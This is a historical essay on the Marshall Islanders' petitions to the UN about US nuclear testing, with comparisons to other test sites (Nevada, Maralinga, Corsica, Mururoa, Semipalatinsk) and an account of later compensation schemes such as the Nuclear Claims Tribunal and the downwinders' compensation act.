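The Americans gave their fullest answer on precautions. They drew up a danger area that contained no inhabited part of the territory and, according to a news report of the time, covered 500,000 square miles. They promised more weather stations, computers to predict the path of fallout, aircraft to follow the clouds, and monitors with two-way radios on 16 islands, including Rongelap. They saw no need to move anyone beforehand, though they said they had complete evacuation plans. The Commission also expected the bombs to be generally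 smaller than those of 1954. These measures addressed what had gone wrong with Bravo, which had been larger than expected.

The draft reply was weaker on safety instruction. The petitioners had explained that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much danger if they had known not to drink their water after the radioactive dust settled. The reply promised trained American monitors within easy reach but no lessons for the islanders, who would still have had to wait for an American to tell them whether their water was safe.

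Nearly two years after the request for medical training, the Americans were still only promising to teach Marshallese practitioners and health aides "all basic emergency measures".

Compensation was the least satisfactory part of the response. In December 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the Defense Department would consider claims from Rongelap and Utirik only if they were submitted within a year of the accident, and that he knew of none so far (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). In May 1955, two months after that deadline, the State Department (1955) put the total claimed at only $6,000, which it considered a weakness in the American case. It asked Strauss what the Commission had spent on housing, hospital care, livestock and crops, so that the delegation could present a larger figure, which the Department considered more accurate. Neither letter explains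 how the islanders were supposed to learn about the deadline, so the small total is poor evidence of how much they had lost.

The people moved from Bikini and Enewetak were also still waiting for compensation or the return of their land, according to the second petition. In drafting the American reply, officials conceded that the Marshallese "do have cause for dissatisfaction", because land claims in other districts had been settled first. The officials could report only that departments in Washington had recently agreed on general terms. After attempts to settle Marshallese land claims had failed, Kabua (1959) again asked the Council for help in *Petition from Representative Amata Kabua Concerning the Pacific Islands*.

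In 1956 the petitioners were more positive than this list suggests. They wrote that their second set of requests had "to some degree" been met to their satisfaction. The people of Rongelap, who were living on Ejit, a small island in Majuro Atoll, had good food and housing and excellent medical care, but their leaders feared that a long stay there would damage their society. The petitioners' praise deserves some weight because they also complained freely about the tests and the land. But they wrote it before the precautions were put into practice in the new tests.

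On 29 March 1956 the Council voted nine to four for a resolution on this second petition, over objections from India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria. The resolution recommended all necessary precautions and urgent steps to settle the just claims of the people from Bikini and Enewetak.

### What officials feared

After the 1954 vote, Sears wrote to the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the petition had been the session's most important item for the United States. He warned that the United States might lose the support of "even our closest Allies" if there were a second accident. He also thought the delay in paying the Bikini people was drawing growing criticism, and urged prompt settlements for Rongelap and Utirik. Lodge agreed, and worried that American promises would look like "so much sound and fury signifying nothing". In September the acting Secretary of State, Smith (1954),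 forwarded both letters to Strauss and asked what the Commission was doing. Strauss did not send a detailed reply until December.

These letters are franker than the speeches. On 13 July Sears told the Council that the tests had not seriously injured anyone. Ten days later he wrote privately of an accident that had caused "injury to a number of Marshallese as well as Americans and Japanese". The Japanese were the crew of the fishing boat Lucky Dragon. One of them died that September.

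Officials were also less sure of their legal position than they sounded. A State Department lawyer, Meeker (1954), in *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, called it "not invincible" and advised making every effort to keep the question from the Court. *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, a State Department position paper for the American delegation, shows that the United States intended to keep testing and did not want to be seen ignoring even a non-binding opinion. The department also wanted the publicity to end as soon as possible. It told its embassies to seek support from friendly governments, but India did not raise the issue at the next General Assembly.

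### Did the petition change anything?

A petition has influence only if a change in the decision can be traced to it. This one didn't stop the tests, and some of the improvements began without it. Strauss wrote that the Americans had greatly enlarged the danger area immediately after Bravo, weeks before the islanders finished the petition. He credited Midkiff with the idea of building houses on Jaluit so that the Bikini people could fish there.

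The petition certainly influenced the Council's wording, since the resolution endorsed the precautions the islanders had requested. It also gave American diplomats a reason to press other departments about safety and compensation. Its effect on the test plans is less certain. The draft reply of 1956 presented the monitors and weather stations as compliance with the petition, but it was written to satisfy the Council. Bravo had also hurt American servicemen and Japanese fishermen, so military planners had good reason to improve their forecasts even without the petition. A planning paper that cited the petition to justify a particular measure would be much better evidence, but there is no such paper among these letters.

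Stronger evidence of influence comes from 1961, when the United States was considering new atmospheric tests. *Nuclear Tests in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1961), a memorandum of a meeting that October, describes a cable from Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, on the importance of avoiding the trust territory. A few days later, in *Letter from Rusk to Seaborg*, the Secretary of State gave the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission similar advice. He expected hostile questions at the United Nations and feared that the Court might order an immediate halt. He mentioned the injuries on Rongelap and the charge that Americans were protecting themselves by exposing their "Asian wards". The islanders would also probably have to vote one day on their future relationship with the United States, and the tests were unpopular among them.

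The United States held its 1962 Pacific tests mainly around Christmas Island and Johnston Atoll, and it never tested in the Marshall Islands again. Rusk did not cite either petition, and Britain's willingness to lend Christmas Island also mattered. But several of his reasons came from the dispute the petitioners had started, including the possible court case that the Council had voted down in 1954. If the petitioners influenced the decision, they did so seven years late, and part of the risk moved to another inhabited island.

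### The later tests and the return to Rongelap

Most of the 67 US tests in the Marshall Islands came after the first petition, including 17 in 1956 and 33 in 1958. The largest were about five megatons in 1956 and nine in 1958, well below Bravo's 15. No later test caused anything like Bravo's fallout on an inhabited atoll, so the most important assurance, that there would be no second accident on that scale, held. But the 1956 reply also claimed convincing assurance that the tests would not endanger any human being "in any way". That claim is hard to defend, because smaller amounts of fallout did reach inhabited atolls.

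American forecasts of when the people of Rongelap could go home kept slipping. In July 1954 Midkiff expected to delay their return for possibly another year. In December Strauss expected them home by May 1955. The 1956 draft put their return in early autumn of that year, and they went home in mid-1957.

When the islanders returned, as they had asked to, they had to rely on the Commission's judgement of whether the atoll was safe. It was still more radioactive than other inhabited places. Strauss had reported in 1954 that his medical teams expected no permanent damage to the exposed people's health, but in the 1960s doctors began to find thyroid tumours among them. Most of the tumours probably resulted from the original exposure, so they do not by themselves prove that the return was unsafe. In 1985 the community left again because it no longer trusted the official assurances. Being heard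 helped the islanders less than it might have, because the government that answered them also controlled nearly all the information about their island.

### Project 4.1

Within days of Bravo, American doctors began treating and studying the exposed islanders. The study, Project 4.1, was about how humans respond to beta and gamma radiation from fallout. The same doctors cared for the patients and collected the data, which is partly why people still disagree about the study's purpose.

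The most serious accusation is that the United States deliberately exposed the islanders to study them. Those who believe this cite a list of experiments, dated November 1953, that already includes Project 4.1. Historians who accept the official account think someone added the entry after the accident. A committee that President Clinton appointed to investigate Cold War radiation experiments reported in 1995 that it had found no evidence of deliberate exposure. But it criticised some of the procedures the doctors carried out for research, and how they had explained their work to the islanders.

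Southwick's bundle of news stories contains an early example of the problem with consent. In late March 1954 a doctor arrived in Majuro and told Neas, a local official, that the medical team needed about 100 blood samples from Marshallese people for comparison when treating the injured. According to Neas, the doctor did not intend to explain this to the donors. Neas protested, so the team met the islanders on 5 April, gave them an explanation and took the samples the next day. Waugh did not name Project 4.1, but its researchers did compare the exposed people with others from Majuro. It is unclear from Neas's account whether the donors understood the explanation or felt able to refuse.

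The return to Rongelap added to the suspicion. In 1958 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which ran the later medical surveys, wrote that people living on the atoll would provide valuable data about radiation. The people who examined the islanders thus had a scientific reason to want them there, and the islanders deserved to know that before deciding whether to return. This does not prove that officials sent them home for research, since the islanders had been asking to go.

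### The people missing from the files

These archives are very good evidence of official motives. Meeker could write that his government's legal case was "not invincible" only because he expected the memorandum to stay private, and few governments would admit this in public. The archives are also reliable on dates, votes and changes of wording, although many surviving texts are drafts that officials may have altered before using them.

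The archives are much less reliable on what happened to individual Marshallese. One later account claims the American authorities suspended Heine from his post in retaliation for the 1956 petition. This claim appears to rest on a single conference presentation, and the papers from March 1956 neither confirm it nor rule it out. They list Heine as one of twelve signatories, not as the petition's sole author. His personnel file, or letters between his superiors that spring, would be much better evidence.

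Most islanders did not sign the petitions. The committee consisted largely of teachers, officials, businessmen and chiefs, and although Heine and Anien collected other people's ideas, they did not record whose. Waugh's stories include a few other islanders' views. John Anjain, the magistrate of Rongelap, said his people were unhappy about not going home and feared "the fate of Bikini". Another man from the atoll asked Waugh to tell the Americans not to drop the bomb again, because his people had done nothing wrong. Both men spoke to an American reporter on an American base, while depending on the Americans for food and shelter. Researchers recorded many more islanders decades later, but by then illness, exile and long disputes over compensation had shaped what people remembered.

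## Other nuclear test programmes compared

The Marshall Islanders could petition the United Nations, but they had no vote in the United States and no government of their own. Some people near other test sites had more power. Utah's ranchers and Corsicans could vote in the countries that planned to test near them, and Australia and New Zealand could take France to court. Aboriginal people in the South Australian desert had almost nobody to speak for them. Comparing these cases gives a rough idea of which kinds of power made a difference.

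### Voters downwind of Nevada

The United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Test managers preferred to test when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so much of the fallout landed on ranches and small towns in southern Utah, northern Arizona and south-eastern Nevada.

*ContamiNATION* (2024), an account of the tests by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reports that some 11,710 sheep were grazing north and east of the site during the spring tests of 1953, and that 4,390 ewes and lambs died that spring and summer. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that fallout had killed them. The owners of a herd that had been about fifty miles from the site sued, and in 1956 Judge Christenson ruled for the government. He changed his mind in 1982, after internal documents had come to light, and found that officials had deceived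 his court, partly by withholding veterinarians' opinions that radiation had contributed to the deaths. An appeals court disagreed and let the 1956 ruling stand.

The Commission gave people similar assurances, for example in its booklet of early 1955. That February, Commissioner Thomas Murray privately told his colleagues that nothing must interfere with the tests. His remark suggests that complaints from Utah had little chance of stopping a test series, though it doesn't prove that he thought the fallout was dangerous.

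The downwinders first got a full hearing in court, two decades after the last above-ground test. In *Allen v. United States*, 1,192 plaintiffs claimed that the government had been negligent in running the tests and in failing to tell people how to protect themselves. They blamed fallout for about 500 deaths and injuries. The court tried 24 representative claims in late 1982, hearing 98 witnesses and admitting more than 1,692 exhibits, including newly declassified memoranda. In his ruling, Jenkins (1984) wrote that the case concerned what officials "knew or should have known", and whether they had a duty to tell their own people. He found the government liable in some of the claims. The appeals court overturned this because the law protects the government from suits over its policy choices (LSU, *Atomic Fallout Cases*), which left open whether the warnings had been adequate.

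The tests did change in ways that helped the downwinders. The Commission limited the size of the Nevada explosions and sent its largest bombs to the Pacific. It also began to use taller towers and balloons, which kept more soil out of the fireball and so reduced local fallout. Officials may have made these changes because they expected trouble from American voters, which is different from responding to what the downwinders said. Many people in the region supported the tests, out of patriotism or because the site provided jobs, so their representatives had little reason to object.

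### Aboriginal people and the British tests

Britain held twelve major nuclear tests in Australia between 1952 and 1957, at the Monte Bello Islands off the west coast and at Emu and Maralinga in the South Australian desert. Australia was the affected state, but its government was also Britain's partner and expected access to British scientific knowledge in return for hosting the tests.

A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, investigated the tests three decades later. *The Report of the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia* (McClelland, Fitch and Jonas, 1985) concluded that Prime Minister Robert Menzies had apparently agreed to host the tests without consulting his cabinet or any scientist about the hazards. The British and Australian governments tried to persuade Australians that the tests were necessary and safe, and tried harder once most Australians opposed them.

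Before the fourth test, Australia set up a safety committee of its own scientists that could in effect veto a test. This was more than the Marshallese or the downwinders had, but it protected people poorly. British officials vetted the members and didn't give them enough information to judge the next two tests. One member, the physicist Ernest Titterton, was willing to hide information from his own government and colleagues when he thought this would help the British. The commissioners called him "their man", meaning Britain's. They found that the committee had at times been deceitful and had allowed unsafe firings.

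Aboriginal people were in much greater danger than other Australians because many of them lived outdoors, moved through the desert and ate food from it. Many could not vote in federal elections until 1962. For the 1953 tests at Emu, the authorities gave a single patrol officer, Walter MacDougall, the impossible job of finding and warning people scattered across more than 100,000 square kilometres. They fired the first bomb in wind conditions that an earlier British study had shown would produce unacceptable fallout, and their firing criteria did not account for the people downwind at Wallatinna and Welbourn Hill.

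Aboriginal witnesses from that area described a black mist that rolled over their camps and made people sick. An earlier scientific review had found no evidence that the tests had injured any Aboriginal people, but the reviewers had spoken almost only to people with an interest in defending the safety measures. The commissioners listened to the witnesses and decided that their accounts, which people had passed on for years before the public heard of them, agreed well enough to be credible. Weather modelling also showed that such a mist was possible. The commissioners accepted that the mist had occurred and might have made some people temporarily ill, though fear could also have caused the vomiting. They could not decide whether it had contributed to the blindness of Yami Lester, one of the witnesses.

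Officials chose Maralinga in the false belief that its traditional owners no longer used the land. They discouraged and ignored reports of Aboriginal people in the area. In 1957 soldiers found the Milpuddie family on contaminated ground, and the authorities kept the incident quiet for nearly 30 years. The commissioners thought that if nobody had been injured or killed in the 1956 tests, that was luck. People kept living in the prohibited zone for six years after the tests, and some died when the authorities told them to leave.

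Some officials who called the tests safe believed what they said. In the early 1950s, those who set international radiation standards assumed that doses below some threshold did no harm apart from genetic damage. By 1965 they assumed that any exposure might carry some risk. This partly excuses some British and American assurances about small doses, but it doesn't excuse firing a bomb upwind of people whom the planners had forgotten.

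No Aboriginal objection seems to have altered the tests. Britain began testing its hydrogen bombs in the central Pacific in 1957, and a 1958 agreement with the United States greatly reduced its need for a separate test site. Smaller experiments with radioactive material continued at Maralinga until 1963.

### Corsica's refusal

Corsicans stopped a French nuclear test site before it was used. In January 1960 French planners secretly toured Corsica and chose an abandoned silver mine, the Argentella, for underground explosions. Fewer than 8,000 people lived within 15 kilometres. Corsicans learned of the plan in April, when the atomic energy minister flew in with a delegation. One Corsican senator complained that he "had been much more informed than consulted".

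Corsicans objected quickly and in large numbers. About 1,200 people marched in Calvi, a town of 1,600. In Ajaccio, the largest city, a two-hour general strike closed the shops and factories, and about 8,000 people marched. The organisers included communists, socialists and conservatives. Corsican politicians took their complaint to the prime minister, Michel Debré, who had already replied in writing that the explosions could not endanger any living thing. By June the government had dropped the plan.

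Declassified police reports from that spring make the Corsicans' influence easier to trace than the Marshallese's. Police analysts repeatedly warned Paris that anger over the site was spreading and might feed separatism while France was already fighting a war in Algeria. The planners had wanted to use Corsica, and the protests are the best explanation of why they didn't, although Debré claimed that the government had never made a final decision, and the planners knew they would need another site for larger bombs.

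France carried out its tests in places where people had less power. It exploded its first underground devices in the Algerian Sahara in 1961. Several of those explosions leaked radioactive material, which discredited Debré's assurance. From 1966 France tested above ground in French Polynesia, whose people had far less political influence in Paris than the Corsicans.

### Japan and the treaty of 1963

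When Bravo exploded, the Lucky Dragon was fishing for tuna about 160 kilometres away with a crew of 23. The boat was outside the danger zone the United States had announced, so the men had no warning. They came home sick, and one later died. Inspectors also found contaminated tuna in other boats' catches, and the price of fish collapsed.

This made the danger personal for millions of people who had never been near Bikini. Nishimoto (1995), in *History of Hiroshima*, credits housewives and fishmongers in Tokyo with starting a petition against hydrogen bombs. In May 1954, a group in the city's Suginami ward wrote the best-known version, which called for "a signature drive involving the entire nation". It had 250,000 signatures within a month and 20 million by the end of 1955, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment*. *The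 Power of Protest* puts the eventual total at 32 million, about a third of Japan's population.

The Japanese government was more cautious than the petitioners, because it depended on the United States for its defence. Its foreign minister said in April 1954 that Japan would cooperate with the American tests. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability. It kept testing, so the petitioners did not get what they had asked for.

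The campaign had more influence as part of a wider movement. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing in April 1954. Later in the decade scientists found radioactive strontium from fallout in milk and children's teeth, including in the United States, so American parents had the same reason to object as Japanese parents. Thousands of scientists petitioned for a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, and President Eisenhower told his advisers that year that world opinion was pushing the United States towards a halt.

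The halt lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States soon followed. Negotiations for a permanent ban had stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell from small earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, but Soviet leaders suspected the inspectors would spy. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American, British and Soviet governments set this problem aside. Their Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

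The treaty greatly reduced exposure to new fallout, including for the people of Utah. It also suited the governments that signed it, because it still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers went on to hold more of those than they ever had above ground. Too much else happened in the nine years between the Japanese petition and the treaty for us to attribute the treaty to the petition. At most, the petitioners helped make fallout a political problem that American and Soviet leaders eventually wanted to get rid of.

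### Australia and New Zealand against France

France did not sign the treaty. It tested above ground in Polynesia in 1966, 1967 and 1968, and again every year from 1970. Its main site, Mururoa, is about 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland. Protest vessels sailed into the test area in 1972 and delayed the tests by several weeks, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website.

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the International Court of Justice. Australia asked the judges to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and order France to stop. France replied that the court plainly had no jurisdiction and refused to take part. In an interim order that June, the court said France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while the cases continued. France held two more series of tests anyway, in the summers of 1973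 and 1974, and Australia reported fallout from both.

France then changed course in stages, as the International Court of Justice recounted in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). On 8 June 1974 the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. Two days later France told New Zealand in a note that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July Giscard dropped this qualification and said that the round of atmospheric tests would be the last. Australia's attorney-general complained in September that France had still not given a firm commitment. In October the French defence minister said that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he agreed when someone pointed out that he had not added "in the normal course of events".

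The judges held in December, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France to stop atmospheric testing in the South Pacific. They reasoned that Australia therefore had what it wanted and there was nothing left to decide. They never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. Australia had asked for a declaration on that point, but the majority treated it as only a means of ending the tests.

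It is hard to say how much the lawsuits achieved. The French foreign minister told the United Nations that France had reached "a stage in our nuclear technology" that allowed it to continue underground. NZHistory instead credits continuing protests with forcing the tests underground. France had begun testing underground in Algeria in 1961, so the basic technique was not new in 1974, though the coral atolls and the larger bombs France developed in the Pacific raised new difficulties. In May 1973 a French minister had said that the protests would not change the programme. When Australia filed its written argument that November, it had seen no sign that France would change its plans for tests in 1974 and 1975. France's position changed within a few months, and one obvious possible cause is the election of a new president.

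The cases more clearly influenced the form of France's promise. France had announced a plan that it could have abandoned, and the International Court of Justice made it a legal obligation, but only for atmospheric tests. According to NZPA's *No Protest*, New Zealand's prime minister was unlikely in February 1975 to protest formally even if France set off an underground test while he was visiting Paris. France tested under the Polynesian atolls until 1996. New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, but the judges refused because the 1974 judgment concerned atmospheric tests.

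The people living closest to Mururoa had no part in either case. French Polynesia belonged to France, so it could not sue as a state. Fiji asked to join the proceedings, but its request lapsed when the cases ended.

### Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union conducted 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, on the Kazakh steppe, starting in 1949. More than a million people lived in the surrounding region, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing (Nevada-Semipalatinsk Antinuclear Campaign), 1989-1991*. They learned very little about the risks. The authorities studied the effects of radiation on local people at a clinic disguised as a centre for brucellosis, a cattle disease.

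By 1989 all the tests were underground, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made public criticism safer. That February radioactive gas escaped from two explosions. Less than two weeks later the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for re-election, used a scheduled television appearance to demand that the site close, as Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024) recounts. Three days later thousands of people rallied outside the Writers' Union in Almaty, where Suleimenov announced a movement called "Nevada", after the American site that downwinders were trying to close.

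Suleimenov could also put the movement's demands to the new Soviet parliament in Moscow. Bowdoin College's *Nevada-Semipalatinsk* (2023) describes peace lessons in Kazakh schools and supporting demonstrations in the United States, Japan and West Germany. After a test on 19 October 1989, the campaigners threatened a strike at all the republic's major enterprises if another took place, and none did. *August 29 is The International Day against Nuclear Tests*, by the Kazakh state news agency Kazinform, credits the movement with halting 11 of the 18 explosions planned for that year.

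On 29 August 1991, a week after the failed coup in Moscow, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site by decree. Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the Polygon* points out that the final decision came from above and was an easy political win for a new leader. That seems a fair account of the decree, since the Soviet government could no longer do much to stop him. It explains much less about the nearly two years before the decree, when no tests took place at the site. The Soviet Union still had a working nuclear programme then, and it faced a strike threat. The military held one more test, in October 1990, but on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

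### What might explain the differences

The table sets the cases against the first four levels of being heard.

| Exposed people | Notice | Hearing | Reasoned answer | Influence on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada and Utah downwinders | Warnings after the decision, with unreliable assurances | Lawsuits, mostly decades later | Denials that fallout had done harm | None clearly traced; officials may have anticipated complaints |
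| Aboriginal Australians | Almost none | None until the inquiry of 1984–85 | None at the time | None found |
| Corsicans | Late, but before work on the site began | Meetings with ministers | A letter from the prime minister, with overconfident claims | Strong: France dropped the site |
| Japanese fishermen and public | None before Bravo | Petitions and diplomacy | Payment, but no halt | Indirect, through the movement for a test ban |
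| Australia and New Zealand | Announced danger zones, but no say | A court case without France | Letters that called the tests lawful and the fallout negligible | On the form of France's promise; disputed on timing |
| People near Semipalatinsk | Almost none for 40 years | Rallies and the Soviet parliament from 1989 | Partial | Strong on the halt from late 1989; weaker on the final decree |

Having a government take up the case seems to help, but it isn't essential. Australia and New Zealand could sue, measure fallout and hold France to its statements. The Corsicans did better without a foreign government's support. The Marshallese had India's support at the United Nations but still lost the vote. Government protection failed badly for Aboriginal Australians, because the government that should have protected them had agreed to the tests.

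The results correspond more closely to whether people had allies inside the testing state. Corsica had mayors, senators and national parties, and the Kazakh movement had an elected deputy and workers who could strike. In both places local people could make trouble that the central government feared. Utah fits less well. The downwinders there could vote for senators and congressmen, but for years few of those politicians wanted to challenge the programme. Many became allies only after new evidence of harm emerged.

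It also helped if the testing government could make concessions and still keep its nuclear weapons programme. Corsica's protesters asked France to test elsewhere, and it could use the Sahara. The 1963 treaty left the superpowers free to test underground, and France chose the same alternative in 1974. The Soviet military still had its test site at Novaya Zemlya. Moving tests was a smaller concession than ending them, even when digging a shaft cost more than building a tower. But having an alternative did not by itself stop atmospheric testing. The United States held its first fully contained underground explosion in 1957 and still fired bombs above ground in Nevada in 1958 and 1962. France went from underground tests in Algeria back to atmospheric ones in Polynesia.

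These cases are therefore most consistent with a combination of two factors: people near the site, or their allies, made testing there politically difficult, and the government had somewhere else to test.

### Did protest only affect the timing?

A sceptic would give protest much less credit and argue that governments stopped atmospheric tests once they had learned what they needed from them or could learn it underground. Britain stopped testing in Australia after it gained American help. The 1963 treaty also made it harder for new countries to develop bombs, which suited the three that signed first. Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests for a year and a half from 1985, well before Suleimenov's broadcast, and by 1991 his state was collapsing.

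This reading explains well why most protests changed the place or method of testing and so few ended it. It explains Corsica less well, because the technical case for the site did not change between April and June 1960. It also separates strategic interests from public opinion too sharply, since protest can work by changing what is in a government's interest. Eisenhower worried about world opinion because he wanted allies, and French police worried about Corsican anger because they feared another Algeria.

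Even if protest affected only the timing, that could matter a great deal. If France had moved underground in 1972, Polynesians would have avoided the fallout from two more summers of atmospheric tests. Cancelling eleven explosions at Semipalatinsk reduced the risk of another gas leak.

Six cases can't settle the argument, because each of the three explanations could be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. The cases also affected each other. The 1963 treaty changed testing in both Nevada and Kazakhstan, and France might never have tested in Polynesia if Corsica had accepted testing at the mine. Knowing that a campaign succeeded can also make its allies look more powerful than they were. A fairer test would rate each group's allies before looking at the result, and would include sites that rarely appear in histories of protest. China, for example, tested in the atmosphere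 over Xinjiang until 1980, and the people living there had little chance to leave a record of any objection.

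## Compensation claims and human rights inquiries after the tests

Most people who lived near the test sites had little or no say while the tests went on. Decades later, claims officers, judges and United Nations investigators heard from many of them about the harm the tests had done. The United States paid for separate compensation schemes for the Marshallese and for its own downwinders. Neither scheme required sick people to prove that fallout had caused their illness, and the promised sums were similar, but only the scheme for downwinders had enough money to pay them in full.

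### The settlement of 1986

The trusteeship over the Marshall Islands ended on 21 October 1986, when the Compact of Free Association came into force and made the islands a self-governing state with close ties to the United States. In Section 177 of the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for loss or damage from the tests. Under a separate agreement that set the terms, the United States put $150 million into a fund, and the Marshallese government accepted this as "the full settlement of all claims, past, present and future". It settled on behalf of all its citizens, as India did three years later for the victims of Bhopal.

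The fund's managers were supposed to invest the money and pay out $18 million a year for 15 years, or $270 million altogether. The people of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utirik were to receive $183.75 million of this. Another $45.75 million was for awards by a new Nuclear Claims Tribunal, and the rest was for health care, radiation surveys and the Tribunal's running costs.

In return, the Marshallese gave up their lawsuits. The people of Bikini and others had been suing the United States for billions of dollars, and in 1984 a judge allowed part of the Bikini case to go forward. The same court dismissed it after the settlement. The people of Bikini sued again when the Tribunal could not pay them, but an appeals court rejected that case in 2009. OHCHR reports that the courts dismissed these suits because the agreement had taken away their jurisdiction.

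If the Marshallese had kept suing, they might have received nothing, as happened to Utah's downwinders when they lost *Allen v. United States* on appeal in 1987. But the Marshallese cases were partly about land, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, though no court ever decided what the land claim was worth.

Settling future claims also meant guessing at harm that nobody had found yet. A "changed circumstances" clause therefore lets the Marshall Islands ask the US Congress for more money, though Congress does not have to pay. The Marshall Islands can ask only if the loss arose or came to light after the agreement took effect, nobody could reasonably have identified it before then, and it makes the settlement "manifestly inadequate".

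The Marshallese government used the clause in its 2000 petition. A State Department working group concluded in 2004 that the petition did not meet the criteria, and OHCHR reported in 2024 that Congress had still not acted on it. The Americans judged for themselves whether the condition applied, as they had in 1954, when the petitioners asked for precautions if more tests were "absolutely necessary".

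### The Nuclear Claims Tribunal

The Marshall Islands set up the Tribunal in 1987, and it handled illness and land claims differently. From 1991, sick people had to show only that they had been in the islands during the testing years and had a condition on the Tribunal's list, which drew on American compensation laws. The award for each condition was fixed, with a maximum of $125,000. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had made them ill, because doctors usually can't tell whether radiation or something else caused a particular tumour.

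Communities claimed for damage to their atolls, and these cases were more like ordinary trials. Appraisers estimated what the land would have earned in rent, scientists estimated the cost of cleaning it up, and an official called the Defender of the Fund argued against the claims. The Tribunal made this award to the people of Bikini in March 2001:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Past and future loss of the use of the atoll | $278.0 million |
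| Clean-up and restoration | $251.5 million |
| Suffering and hardship | $33.8 million |
| Total | $563.3 million |
| Paid by the Tribunal in 2002 and 2003 | about $2.3 million |

The payments came to 0.4 per cent of the award. The people of Bikini had received much more from other sources, including $75 million from their share of the same fund and separate American trust funds for resettlement. But the Tribunal had taken earlier payments into account when it set the award, so by its calculation most of the $563 million was still owed.

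The estimated clean-up cost depended on how much radiation counted as safe. The Tribunal used a limit of 15 millirem a year, which the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends for cleaning up contaminated sites. The US Department of Energy applies a limit of 100 millirem in the Marshall Islands, which the Marshallese government calls a double standard. The Environmental Protection Agency explains that its stricter limit applies only until a clean-up is finished, after which the limit in the United States is also 100. That is a fair answer for places already cleaned up, but a weaker one for Bikini, where the Tribunal was estimating the cost of a clean-up that had yet to happen.

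The Tribunal assessed more than $2.3 billion in claims. The $45.75 million set aside for its first 15 years of awards would have covered about 2 per cent of that. Individuals did better than communities, receiving about three quarters of the roughly $97 million that the Tribunal awarded for illness, but OHCHR found that no claimant had received full compensation. It also found that the Tribunal had made no awards on claims from atolls other than Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utirik, the only four that the United States recognises as affected. The unrecognised atolls include Ailuk, which American officials chose not to evacuate after Bravo.

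The Tribunal's judges arguably had little reason to be frugal, because they were setting a bill that they hoped another country would pay. Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, reviewed the Tribunal's procedures in 2003 and found them fair and much like those of American courts. He did the review for the Marshallese side, so it doesn't entirely answer this concern. The $2.3 billion, which the United States never agreed to pay, is probably best understood as a careful estimate of loss under stated rules.

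### Is the matter settled?

The United States says it has fully settled all claims and given more than $600 million to the affected communities, according to Reuters' *UN urges more US action on Marshall Islands nuclear legacy*. OHCHR's 2024 report cites a higher US government estimate of $850 million, which includes payments from before the Compact. By either total, the Marshallese received several times the $150 million that people usually quote.

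There are also reasonable arguments for treating the settlement as final. A government has little reason to settle if claimants can ask for more whenever the money runs short, and about 58 per cent of Marshallese voters approved the Compact in a 1983 referendum.

In October 2026, the Marshallese delegation asked the UN Human Rights Council how its people could have justice while those responsible insisted the matter was closed, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The delegation's complaint is partly about who was in charge when the United States and the Marshall Islands made their agreement. OHCHR points out that the Marshall Islands was then still under American authority, and that the Americans controlled information the islanders could not fully see. It cites a 2019 advisory opinion in which the International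 Court of Justice doubted that a colony could freely make an international agreement with the state that ruled it.

That opinion concerned Britain and Mauritius and was not binding. No court has applied its reasoning to Section 177. But the point about information is strong regardless of the law, because nobody can sensibly put a price on future harm while the other side holds most of the evidence about it.

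In 2024 the two governments renewed the economic parts of the Compact for 20 years. The American aid package is worth about $2.3 billion, which is easy to confuse with the Tribunal's similar total. The new money is mostly for public services and a trust fund, and OHCHR notes that the agreements do not change the 1986 settlement and are not presented as reparations. They do include $5 million for a museum and research centre and $10 million to improve access to the Marshall Islands' existing documents on the tests. The United States may attach any conditions it likes to this money.

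### What American downwinders received

American downwinders also first sought compensation in court. In *Allen*, Judge Jenkins upheld 10 of the 24 claims tried as test cases. One of the appeals judges who overturned his ruling expressed sympathy for the cancer victims but wrote that their plight was a matter for Congress. In 1988, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act two years later. Downwinders qualified for $50,000 by showing that they had lived in a listed county of Utah, Nevada or Arizona for long enough during the tests and had later developed a listed cancer. People who had taken part in atmospheric tests could claim $75,000, and uranium miners $100,000. By the time the scheme lapsed in June 2024, it had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 40,000 people.

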